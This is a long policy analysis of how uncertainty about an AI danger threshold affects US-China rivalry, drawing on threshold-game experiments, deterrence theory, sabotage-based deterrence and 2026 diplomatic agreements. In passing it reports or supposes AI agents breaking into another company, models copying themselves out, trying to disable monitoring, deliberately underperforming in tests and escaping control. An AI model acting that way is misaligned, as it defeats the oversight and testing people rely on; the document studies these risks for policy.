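Groups contributed about half as much when they did not know where the threshold was, but uncertainty about the damage from crossing it did not reduce contributions. Only four of the 20 groups with an unknown threshold contributed enough to have any chance of success. Their chances were between 7% and 20%, and all four failed when the wheel was spun.

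The incentives explain most of this. If a group needs exactly 150 chips and is about to buy 150, a player who leaves out one expensive chip saves €0.95, net of the €0.05 it would have paid back, but then loses €15. Nobody wants to do that, even if the loss might be only €10. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the group is about to buy 200, leaving out one chip still saves €0.95, but it raises the chance of losing €15 by only 1%, an average cost of €0.15. Every player therefore wants to leave out a chip, and then another. The group would be better off if nobody did, because each missing chip costs the ten members €2 altogether and saves only €1.

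Players who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than the others but then bought far fewer chips. Among those who were missing only the threshold, 82% gave less than they had pledged, as did 75% of those who knew neither number. Among players who knew the threshold, 98% gave at least what they had pledged. In a questionnaire afterwards, players said they had chosen their proposals partly to get others to contribute. An assessor should therefore be wary of a government that supports a strict joint limit while nobody knows the threshold, since it may mainly want its rival to stop.

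### How narrow the range has to be

If a wide range makes cooperation fail and an exact threshold lets it succeed, behaviour should change at some width in between. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated this critical width and tested it. Withholding one chip saves a player €0.95 but adds an expected loss of €15 divided by the width of the range. These amounts are equal at a width of 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Below that width, a player who trusts the others to contribute does best by contributing too, while above it each player gains by giving less.

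They compared five ranges, all centred on 150 chips, with ten groups of ten for each:

| Possible thresholds | Width | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

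The change came where the formula predicted. With a width of 10, the six groups that weren't certain to succeed still had at least a 30% chance. With a width of 20, every group failed, even though narrowing the range from 100 to 20 made players keep their pledges more often. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges match those from 2012, so the two papers probably share those groups, which would make the 2014 paper a less independent confirmation than it first appears.

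The two-state example, in which rivals choose levels of AI capability, also has a critical width. Suppose both states know that people can control AI up to level 40, and that the danger threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a band of width w above that. If both stop at 40, each gets 100 for certain. A state that goes one point further gains 2 if people keep control, but takes a 1/w chance of losing about 100. The gain equals the expected loss when w is 50, so both states can hold at 40 if the band is no wider than that. If the band is wider, each state expects to gain by going past 40.

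When the band is 80 wide, the lowest level at which both states would settle is 60. The risk of catastrophe is then 25%, and each state can expect only 90, compared with 100 if both had stayed at 40. If research narrows the band to a width of 60 by ruling out the highest thresholds, they settle at about 47 and the risk falls to 11%. If it narrows the band to 50, they can both hold at 40 without any risk. Research can thus reduce the danger here even before the band narrows to the critical width, whereas in the chip game it hardly helped before that point.

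Even with a narrow band, holding at 40 depends on trust. A state now wants to hold if it expects its rival to hold, but it still does best by matching a rival that it expects to go further. If better science narrows the range enough, it can turn a race that each state wants to continue into a coordination problem, in which reassurance can help.

### When the range narrows late

Players in these chip games made a single choice and knew the final range from the start, but governments would probably learn about the danger threshold while already racing. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested what happens when better information arrives halfway through.

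In one experiment, 240 people in groups of six played a version of Milinski and colleagues' game. Each player had $40, chose a contribution in each of ten rounds, and would lose 90% of what was left if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of the groups that didn't know the exact threshold unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others learned that it was between $108 and $132.

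| What the group knew | Average total contributed | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| $84 to $156 from round six | $109 | 40% |
| $108 to $132 from round six | $124 | 70% |

The wider warning made little difference, but the narrower one raised contributions immediately, and the groups that received it ended up giving as much as those that had known the threshold all along. This is encouraging, because a poor start need not ruin later cooperation. However, with only ten groups of each kind, the rise from 30% to 70% could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups with the narrow warning reached $132, which would have made them safe, although it would have cost each player just $22 in total. A group that gave the average of $124 still had about a one in three chance of disaster.

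The groups that never got a warning cooperated more than their success rate suggests. When a threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, complete safety costs everything the players have, and a group's best choice is to contribute about $107 and accept a 56% risk. These groups contributed $101, while purely selfish players would have contributed about $11, so their main problem was the high price of safety rather than a lack of cooperation. In the chip game, buying full safety was the best choice for the group, but players still didn't do it.

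Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. Governments may therefore be somewhat more careful if they are convinced that a danger threshold exists, even if nobody can tell them where it is.

### How a feared threshold can sustain caution

*Threatening thresholds* (Diekert, 2017) presents a theoretical model that gives a more optimistic result for unknown thresholds, because people can stay at a level that has already proved safe. Several users share a resource that refills every year but collapses for good if their total use ever exceeds a fixed, unknown threshold. One example is a freshwater reservoir that seawater will spoil if the water level falls too low. Because the reservoir is still fresh, everyone knows the present level of use is safe.

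If the present level of use is valuable enough, there is a cautious equilibrium in which nobody increases their use. A user who took more would gain a little and risk losing a valuable supply, so each holds back as long as the others do. If the present level isn't valuable enough, the users increase their use once, usually by more than is best for the group. If that doesn't cross the threshold, they stay at the new level.

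In the original two-state example, where the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 100, this reasoning leads to the same stopping point as before. Suppose both states have reached 30 and people are still in control. Each state has 90 to lose, and the threshold is somewhere in the remaining 70 points. The expected loss from advancing one more point is therefore 90/70, or about 1.3, which is less than the gain of 2. At 47, each has 107 to lose and only 53 points remain, so the expected loss is about 2 and neither gains by continuing. States that advance safely become more cautious because they have more to lose and fewer points remain where the threshold could be.

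Diekert also finds that users who decide to take more should do so in one step instead of several. Users learn from each step only whether they have crossed the threshold, not how close it is, so the total risk is the same either way and small steps only delay the benefits. This doesn't hold if smaller steps give warning signs, or if overshooting further does more damage. The finding is therefore a poor reason to make large jumps in AI capability when incidents may show that control is weakening.

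The cautious equilibrium has a serious weakness because an aggressive one always exists alongside it. Users who expect the others to empty the reservoir will rush to take a share. Diekert cites experiments by Bochet and colleagues in which players facing a similar choice failed to settle on the cautious outcome, though it isn't clear whether they could communicate.

Applying the model to AI also depends on knowing that the present level is safe. People would soon notice seawater in a reservoir, but hidden misbehaviour or delayed harm could make an unsafe level of AI look safe.

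### Evidence from fishing games

Schill, Lindahl and Crépin (2015), in *Collective action and the risk of ecosystem regime shifts*, studied how people share a resource, such as a fish stock, that may suddenly become much less productive. In their laboratory experiment, groups were more likely to agree on a strategy early when they thought the drop was certain or very likely, and groups that agreed early were more likely to avoid the drop. The threat seems to have helped people cooperate, although its effect depended on how the experimenters explained the probabilities.

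*Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar game played by 256 fishers from four communities on Colombia's Caribbean coast. Groups of four started with 50 imaginary fish and could talk freely. Players earned about $0.14 for each fish they caught, and the fish left behind could reproduce. From the seventh of 16 rounds, most groups faced a climate event that would make the stock recover much more slowly if it fell below 28 fish. A stock of 20 to 27, for instance, would grow by one fish per round instead of ten.

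The event was certain for some groups. For others it had a 50% chance of happening in each round, and for a third set the chance was somewhere between 10% and 90%. Fishers in all three sets took a smaller share of the stock than groups that faced no such event, and they cut back most when the chance was 50%. Cooperation, measured by comparing each catch with a fair and sustainable share, didn't change significantly. Groups that made agreements did better, especially if they set strict quotas instead of promising vaguely to fish less.

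Other studies of fishing had mixed results. *Local response to global uncertainty* (Finkbeiner, Micheli and colleagues, 2018) also found that people in small-scale fisheries reduced their harvest when uncertainty was higher. But in *Catch Uncertainty and Reward Schemes in a Commons Dilemma* (Hopfensitz, Mantilla and Miquel-Florensa, 2019), students and fishermen fished harder and depleted the stock faster when they were unsure how much their effort would catch. *Sustaining local commons in the face of uncertain ecological thresholds* (Schill and Rocha, 2023) analysed the Colombian groups as a whole and found that unequal catches and differences between communities could weaken or even remove the effect of a threshold.

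### Why the results differ

The Colombian fishers studied by Rocha and colleagues always knew where the threshold was. They were unsure only whether the climate event would happen, and leaving 28 fish kept them safe either way. This is closer to the uncertainty about damage that Barrett and Dannenberg tested in the laboratory, which did not harm cooperation either. The fishers' results therefore conflict less than Rocha and colleagues claim with earlier evidence that uncertainty destroys cooperation. Neither experiment suggests that people cooperate well when they don't know where the threshold is.

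The studies also differed in how much people had to give up to be safe. In the chip game, players had to sacrifice nearly all their spending money to be sure of avoiding the loss, and doing nothing led to disaster. In Diekert's model, doing nothing new is safe. The fishers were in between, since they had to limit their catch but could keep earning from a healthy stock.

The fishers also had many rounds to talk, see what was left and adjust. Rocha and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may even have protected trust, because it could hide that somebody was taking too much. That might help a small group of neighbours, but such trust would be dangerous between AI rivals, since a hidden breach could cross the threshold.

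The experiments used different measures of success. Rocha and colleagues counted a fisher who caught less as more careful, whether or not the group kept the stock above 28 fish. Barrett and Dannenberg mainly measured whether groups avoided disaster, and their groups failed even though players gave much more than predicted for purely self-interested players. For a threshold that must not be crossed, Barrett and Dannenberg's stricter measure is more relevant.

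AI combines the difficult features of these experiments. Experts disagree about whether a danger threshold exists, just as the fishers did not know whether the climate event would happen, and also about where it is. Nobody can give reliable probabilities either, whereas players in most of Barrett and Dannenberg's games knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* briefly reviews experiments in which groups don't know the probabilities. Some find that these groups do worse, while others find no significant difference. Earlier research cited in Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues' *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) found that the less people know about the size of a shared resource, the more they overestimate it. If governments make the same mistake, a wide range of threshold estimates will encourage them to believe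 the higher ones.

AI may be easier in one respect. Rivals already have systems that people seem able to control, so they could stay at the present level, as in Diekert's cautious equilibrium, without first making sacrifices to reach safety. They would give up only future gains, though a government may consider that a very large sacrifice if it expects those gains to decide its place in the world.

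### How far students and fishers tell us about governments

The small sums probably matter less than one might expect. In both the chip game and the two-state example, the critical width is the loss from disaster divided by the gain from taking one more step, so multiplying the loss and the gain by a billion leaves it unchanged. But that ratio may be very different for governments than for students who could lose €15.

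Most of these games also lack a prize for leading. A student who buys fewer chips keeps some money but gains nothing from having more than the others. The effect of such a prize is easy to calculate in the two-state example:

| Value of each point of lead | Widest band at which both can hold at 40, if catastrophe is worth 0 | Widest band, if catastrophe is worth −80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 180 |
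| 1 | 50 | 90 |
| 3 | 25 | 45 |

If each point of lead is worth 3, scientists have to narrow the range four times as much as they would if leading were worth nothing. The experiments therefore probably make cooperation look easier than it would be between rivals who want to dominate each other. But a leader who thought losing control would be incomparably worse than losing the race could hold back even if the range were very wide. Experiments with small payments can't show how many leaders think that way.

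Having few players should help. Of the 200 students who knew the threshold in the 2012 experiment, two gave far less than they had pledged, and each caused a group of ten to fail. If one player in a hundred behaves like this, about 10% of groups of ten will fail, compared with 2% of pairs. But a careful state can't make up for a reckless rival the way players in a fund game can make up for someone who gives too little, because the danger depends on whichever state goes furthest.

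Communication also helps, though how much depends on the situation. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which some players started richer than others. Groups were much more likely to succeed when players could announce what they intended to give, partly because richer players could promise to make up for poorer ones. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports better results even in culturally mixed groups when players could share their feelings and expectations, but the determined free riders in those groups didn't change their behaviour. In the chip game, players who didn't know the threshold could communicate just as everyone else could, but they mostly broke their pledges.

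Washington and Beijing would also find it harder to check each other's restraint. The players in Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment saw every contribution after each round, and the fishers could see how many fish were left. No government can see a rival's AI development that completely.

For climate change, Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that early warning signs will narrow the range enough, or arrive early enough, for fear of the threshold to work by itself. They recommend enforcement, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The experiments support similar caution about AI, where expert estimates vary very widely and leading also brings rewards.

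These experiments may still understate the risk of crossing the threshold. The experimenters gave every player in a group the same information about it, so a player who gave too little was usually being selfish or distrustful. In AI development, a government may go past the point its rival considers safe simply because it believes the danger lies further away.

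## Judging whether shared fear deters when rivals' estimates differ

Shared-fate deterrence restrains a state through its own fear, so it works only at capability levels that the state considers dangerous. If two rivals place the danger threshold differently, only one of them will be afraid at capability levels between the two thresholds. That state can stop there, but its rival sees no reason to, and a loss of control in either country could ruin both.

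### What has to be true for shared fear to work

A state that could still advance will hold back out of shared fear if it believes four things:

1. Loss of control in either country would ruin both.
2. Its own next step would make that noticeably more likely.
3. The extra risk outweighs what it would gain from the step.
4. Its rival will stop too.

Deterrence through shared fear doesn't require either state to have weapons that can reach the other's data centres. But in speeches, leaders usually express only the belief that uncontrolled AI would be a catastrophe for everyone. That belief restrains nobody by itself, because a government can sincerely hold it and also think that its next model is nowhere near uncontrollable.

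### Two rivals with different estimates

Suppose that, in the two-state example with its original payoffs, a cautious state is sure the threshold lies between 40 and 60, and a confident state is sure it lies between 80 and 100. Each thinks every level within its range is equally likely.

Neither state sees any risk up to a capability of 40, where each has a payoff of 100. One more point would be worth 2 to the cautious state but would add a 5% chance of losing about 100, so it stops. The confident state sees no risk before 80. If it goes there alone, it expects 180: 60 for surviving, 80 for its capability and 40 for its lead.

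From 40 to 80, the cautious state gains nothing by holding back. When the confident state reaches 50, the cautious state thinks there is a 50% chance of ruin whether or not it stays at 40. Staying gives it an expected value of 45, while catching up gives it 55. It therefore has a reason to follow its rival, even though it considers the danger extreme.

If the true threshold is 50, the confident state crosses it believing it has 30 points to spare. Warning this state how terrible a catastrophe would be doesn't help. When rivals share an estimate, a worse catastrophe can make both stop earlier, but this state sees no chance of catastrophe below 80, so it would go to 80 even if the catastrophe were a thousand times worse.

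Real governments are probably less certain than that. Suppose the confident state admits some chance that the cautious state's estimate is right, and expects the cautious state to stay at 40. It then has to choose between holding at 40, which is worth 100, and going to 80, which is worth 180 if its own estimate is right. The doubt it needs before it will hold depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be:

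| Value of catastrophe to the confident state | Chance it must give the cautious estimate before it holds at 40 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| −80 | 31% |
| −1,000 | 7% |
| −10,000 | 0.8% |

Shared fear can therefore deter rivals even when their estimates differ widely, provided that the more confident government has a little doubt and thinks catastrophe would be far worse than losing the race. An assessor needs to check both conditions, because a government that fails either one will probably keep racing.

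Even if neither government is biased, the more optimistic one determines how much danger both face. If each is equally likely to place the threshold too high or too low, and their errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one places it too high. With five states, the chance is 97%. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. When any member of a group can act for everyone, the group acts too often, because only the most optimistic member has to favor acting.

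### What the cautious state can still do

The cautious state can try persuasion, inducement or force. It has to act before its rival passes 40, when the rival still believes it can safely advance another 40 points.

Persuasion has to make the rival doubt where the threshold is, but, as the table shows, it doesn't have to convince the rival completely. Inducement can work without changing the rival's mind. The confident state expects to gain 80 by going from 40 to 80 alone, so it would want at least 80 in return for stopping. The cautious state expects to lose everything if its rival goes on, so it would give up to 100. A deal is possible because the two disagree, and each would think it got the better deal.

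But such a deal would be hard to keep. Payment in AI chips would help the rival advance later, and the rival could accept payment and continue in secret. The rival would also have a reason to exaggerate its confidence, since a state that seems sure it is safe can ask for more.

Force becomes attractive if the first two fail. The cautious state expects 0 once its rival reaches 60, so even an attack with heavy losses may look worthwhile. The confident state sees no danger at that level and would probably take the attack as an attempt to end its lead. Differing estimates thus weaken shared fear while giving the more fearful state a stronger motive to use force.

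### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states should use the threat of force to keep each other in check, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state makes a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin with spying and then have insiders or hackers quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, they could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and some leaders might consider missiles. Expecting this, no state would make the bid.

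A data centre is hard to protect against such attacks. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could push a project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

A state that is certain it can control its AI would keep developing it under shared-fate deterrence, but may stop under MAIM because it expects a rival to wreck the project.

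MAIM relies partly on fear of lost control. Hendrycks and colleagues give a state two reasons to sabotage a rival's project: the rival might lose control of a powerful AI, or it might keep control and use the AI to dominate everyone else. A government that dismisses the first danger can still act on the second, so MAIM can still deter when estimates of the threshold differ.

Fear of losing control matters more for the kind of project Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter, recursive self-improvement without any human involvement. They think starting it at full speed with today's safeguards would probably lead to a loss of control. Without coordination, they write, whether states start it depends on how likely those states think a loss of control is. They don't expect this shared-fate deterrence to be enough, because they fear officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control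 to avoid falling behind. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

When estimates differ and states rely on shared fear alone, the most confident state determines how far development goes. Under MAIM, the most fearful state does, as long as it is capable of sabotage, because a state can expect to lose its project if "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". In the two-state example, a credible threat from the cautious state could hold both near 40. But the confident state has to believe that its rival would risk a war over AI that the confident state itself considers harmless.

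### Brinkmanship when the risk itself is in dispute

Cold War strategists faced a similar credibility problem, because a threat to start a nuclear war that would destroy both sides is hard to believe. Thomas Schelling's answer in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A state takes steps that could lead to war by accident, such as putting its forces on alert, instead of threatening to start one deliberately. Schelling compared the brink to a steepening slope, where each step down makes it more likely that both sides will slip. The side that can bear less risk eventually backs away.

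Robert Powell turned this idea into formal models, including those in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990). In a typical model, two states take turns choosing whether to raise the risk of disaster or give in, and each has a limit on the risk it will accept. For example, if a state values winning at 100, giving in at 70 and disaster at 0, it will accept a risk of up to 30%. If both states knew each other's limits, the one with the lower limit would give in immediately. A crisis develops because they don't know these limits, and a state that raises the risk again shows that it may be willing to accept more.

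Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) models a situation closer to an AI race. In the model, a state that uses more military force is more likely to win, but it also raises the risk of escalation. Developing AI similarly increases both power and risk, so a state may create a great deal of risk without meaning to threaten anyone.

Schelling acknowledged that nobody on the slope can be sure how steep it is. But brinkmanship works best if both sides have roughly the same idea of the risk and are mainly unsure how much of it the other will accept. If their estimates differ, a state can't frighten its rival by taking risks. The cautious state could go to 45 as a warning, believing that this creates a 25% chance of ruin. The confident state would see no risk, and might welcome the move as a sign that its rival had stopped worrying.

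The states would also misread each other's resolve. When the confident state goes to 50, the cautious state sees a government that seems willing to accept a 50% chance of ruin. It may conclude that its rival is a gambler and turn to threats, although evidence about the danger could have worked better. The confident state may make the opposite mistake and dismiss its rival's alarm as a tactic.

In ordinary brinkmanship, both sides become more frightened as the risk grows, and the side that cares more about the dispute tends to have the advantage. When rivals in an AI race estimate the danger differently, the state that sees the least danger gets ahead, whether or not it cares more about winning. That state may not become afraid until it has passed the true threshold of controllability.

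### Whether sabotage would deter in practice

Much of the criticism of MAIM concerns what states can find out about each other. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) identifies four difficulties. States may watch chips, computing power and data centres while the decisive advance comes from a better algorithm. A breakthrough may come too quickly for spies to report it. It is hard to monitor many laboratories spread across many sites. Spying can also provoke a rival, especially if the spies steal secrets that help their own side.

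The article gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because the company had needed much less infrastructure than American developers. A state that misses such an advance may let a rival become dominant. The opposite error is also dangerous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack.

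Differing estimates make the observability problem worse, and better spying would solve only part of it. If the cautious state correctly observes that its rival is at 45, it still doesn't know whether the rival is knowingly gambling or sees no danger. If the cautious state attacks, the two will disagree about whether the attack was a mistake, even though they have the same facts about the rival's AI.

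Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy examines whether MAIM would happen at all. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney gives this about a 70% chance.
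2. If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. He gives this about 60%.
3. If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. He also gives this about 60%.

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as its supporters expect. Delaney treats the claims as largely independent, which is doubtful if the two governments estimate the danger differently. China would be more likely to attack if it feared loss of control, and the United States would be less likely to back down if it thought its AI was safe.

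Delaney's figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. If China's fear raised the probability of the second claim to 80% and American confidence lowered that of the third to 30%, the chance of that outcome would rise to 39%, and the chance of success would fall to 17%. The 80% and 30% are invented, but they show how a disagreement about the threshold could make a deterrent cause a war.

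Delaney also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. If the Chinese government shares this view, it might watch American laboratories closely and still not be alarmed in time. American officials might also not take a Chinese threat seriously, since China has issued many "final warnings" without following through.

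Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that many objections to MAIM are really objections to a race for superintelligence. With or without MAIM, they argue, rivals would spy on each other, misjudge each other's progress and be tempted to attack. They think that agreed steps of escalation and inspections would at least make this less chaotic. They also think that states won't accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect violations and stop them.

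This reply partly holds when rivals' estimates differ. Unlike shared fear, sabotage can restrain a government that doesn't fear its own AI. Hendrycks and Khoja also want to tie the threat of sabotage to fully autonomous AI research, which two governments could recognise without agreeing on how dangerous it is. They add that a threat needn't be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that limit.

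Their answer is weaker on how a confident rival would interpret an attack. They write that if all other communication fails, a small early act of sabotage can itself show that a state has crossed a line. A government that already sees the danger might understand the message, but one that doesn't could easily conclude that its rival wants to hold it back, and then move its research somewhere safer from attack.

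Hendrycks and Khoja also discuss an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND research institute. A state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage may not deter a determined state. The objection is strongest when the state is confident. In the two-state example, if sabotage only held the confident state at 40, it would lose nothing by trying to go further, because it would have 100 either way. A state that shared its rival's fear would have another reason not to try. To deter a confident state, sabotage has to take away more than the forbidden progress. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would also have to pay to protect its project, and would face more severe measures once its intentions were clear.

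Deterrence may not be the best option when governments disagree about the danger, because evidence or payment might stop a confident rival with less risk of war. The threat of sabotage is most useful in support of these efforts, since a government may negotiate more seriously if it knows it can't simply continue.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither China nor the United States has publicly agreed to limit how capable its AI may become. Their main agreement came from Xi's state visit to Washington on 23 to 25 September 2026. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), they established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between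 their armed forces.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' versions. The wording is almost identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House presented the new name as one both sides had agreed to use.

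This may only be a matter of taste, but it could cause confusion if an official took "SI incident" to mean something far more serious than an ordinary AI failure. The two governments have used the same words differently before. After their May summit in Beijing, both announced a relationship of "strategic stability", but Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that they meant different things by it.

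Berkowitz also pointed out that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. This is a serious gap when estimates differ, because a government reports what it considers serious. The more confident government will probably report less, even though its AI gives its rival more reason to worry. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another American company. Under the published terms, Washington could treat a similar event as a domestic matter, while Beijing might see it as an early sign of lost control.

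The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an escaped AI attacked Chinese networks from American computers, a quick call might persuade Beijing that Washington hadn't ordered the attack. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that some experts valued the working groups it made possible.

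Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Treasury Secretary Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, he instead announced an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He didn't mention testing methods in that account.

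The Chinese account is less specific. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI risks and for keeping AI under human control, but does not mention an agreement on military decisions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further than either account, reporting an agreement on basic safeguards. It adds that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it.

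If the military understanding holds, it should make a war started by a machine less likely. But it does little about the danger threshold, because a laboratory could lose control of a model during training or testing without anyone making a military decision.

### What officials may actually believe

Statements by Xi and Trump are weak evidence of how dangerous their governments think AI is. Xi has called for stronger safeguards more often than Trump, but China is generally behind in AI, so it would gain from American restraint even if it saw little danger. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, as The Straits Times recalled. That remark shows how much he values being ahead, but not where he thinks control would fail.

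Actions are better evidence, but many fit more than one belief. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. A government that feared losing control of AI anywhere might do this, and so might one that only wanted to win. Bessent's explanation was closer to the second motive. He told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

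To judge whether a government fears a nearby threshold, an assessor can ask how much more likely its action would be if it did than if it didn't. Suppose the assessor starts with a 50% estimate that the government is frightened. A frightened government might have a 90% chance of agreeing to an incident channel, but an unworried one might have an 80% chance, because agreeing requires little of it. The agreement would therefore raise the estimate only to 53%. If a government stopped its own leading laboratory from training a new model, the evidence would be much stronger. If a frightened government had a 30% chance of doing this and an unworried one had a 2% chance, the estimate would rise from 50% to 94%.

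By this standard, the public record from September to November contains little evidence of either government's perceived threshold. A government would reveal more by accepting a disadvantage, such as delaying a domestic model that its officials consider too hard to control. An assessor should also look at how officials respond to warnings about their own country's laboratories. A government that demands action only against foreign AI may be more worried about its rival than about losing control of AI.

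### What could bring the estimates closer

Joint testing is probably the most direct way to reduce the disagreement. American and Chinese scientists could agree on a test, such as whether a model tries to disable its monitoring, and then watch the same runs. They would also have to agree beforehand on what each result would mean. Otherwise the confident side could attribute a failure to a fault in one model, while the cautious side took it as a warning about all models.

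The two-state example shows roughly how much a test could achieve. Suppose the confident state gives its rival's lower estimate a 5% chance of being right. A joint test then produces a warning that would certainly appear if the threshold were low, but only 20% of the time if it were high. The confident state should raise that 5% chance to about 21%, which is enough for it to hold at 40 if it values catastrophe at −1,000, but not if it values catastrophe at −80.

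If the rival ran the test alone, the same result would be less convincing. Suppose the confident state thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival would report a warning whatever it found. The report should then raise its estimate from 5% to only about 8%. So most of the value of a joint test comes from both sides being able to trust it.

Shared incident data could help in a similar way, especially if governments had to report specified events, such as a model copying itself to an outside computer, even when they didn't consider them serious. Governments would also have to report how many systems they monitored and how hard they looked for incidents. Otherwise, the more honest government might appear to have the more dangerous AI.

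A scientific panel could weigh the results and explain where experts still disagree. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, already does part of this. Its first edition, in January 2025, had an advisory panel with members from 30 countries, including the United States and China. But a panel can narrow only disagreements that come from different evidence, not those that come from different ideas of how AI research works. Governments may also ignore a conclusion that their own advisers reject.

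### Why rivals doubt warnings and hide findings

A government has good reason to doubt a rival's warning, even an honest one, because the rival gains if the government slows down. In 1958, for example, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and agreed on a system for detecting nuclear tests. A few months later, the United States presented new data suggesting that underground tests would be harder to detect than the experts had thought. Soviet negotiators suspected the Americans were looking for a way out of a test ban, and resisted reopening the question.

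American and Chinese officials already distrust each other over AI. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. An American official who believes the memo may assume that a Chinese request for safety data is another attempt at theft. Chinese officials who watch Washington tighten chip controls may assume that American safety warnings are meant to keep China behind.

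A warning is easier to believe if the government giving it also makes a sacrifice. If Washington delayed an American model and explained why, Beijing could see the sacrifice. Even then, Beijing might suspect that the model had failed or that work was continuing in secret.

Governments also have reasons to hide their findings. A detailed incident report may reveal how capable a model is, how it was trained or which systems are easy to attack. It may also embarrass a favoured company or strengthen domestic calls for regulation. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind METR's assessment of its progress because it could have helped competitors. A government would probably guard similar information even more closely from a rival.

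Deterrence by sabotage adds to this secrecy. If a state expects rivals to attack any project they consider too dangerous, it may fear that reporting a near loss of control could provoke an attack. The AI Frontiers article predicts that states would spread false information to understate their progress for the same reason. States that want both deterrence and honest reporting could promise not to use a reported incident as grounds for sabotage, provided that the state reporting it pauses the system and lets outside experts examine it.

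## Setting a safety buffer and a stopping rule

A developer that wants to stay below the danger threshold has to stop well short of the lowest credible expert estimate of it. This safety buffer has to allow for capability growth between tests, inaccuracy in the tests, and the time it takes to halt. The developer also needs a stopping rule, because it will be under the most pressure to continue when it reaches the limit.

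### What the buffer has to cover

A developer that tests its models every three months could pass a limit the day after one test and not find out until the next. The tests have to include models still in training as well as finished ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable.

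The measurement may be wrong. One reanalysis of METR's time horizons, which estimate the length of tasks a model completes with a 50% success rate, found that they could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Testers may also fail to draw out everything a model can do. They may give it too little time or poor tools, or the model may refuse or deliberately do badly. In the UK AI Security Institute's escape tests, for example, counting Claude Mythos 5.2's refusals as failures would have underestimated its ability almost threefold.

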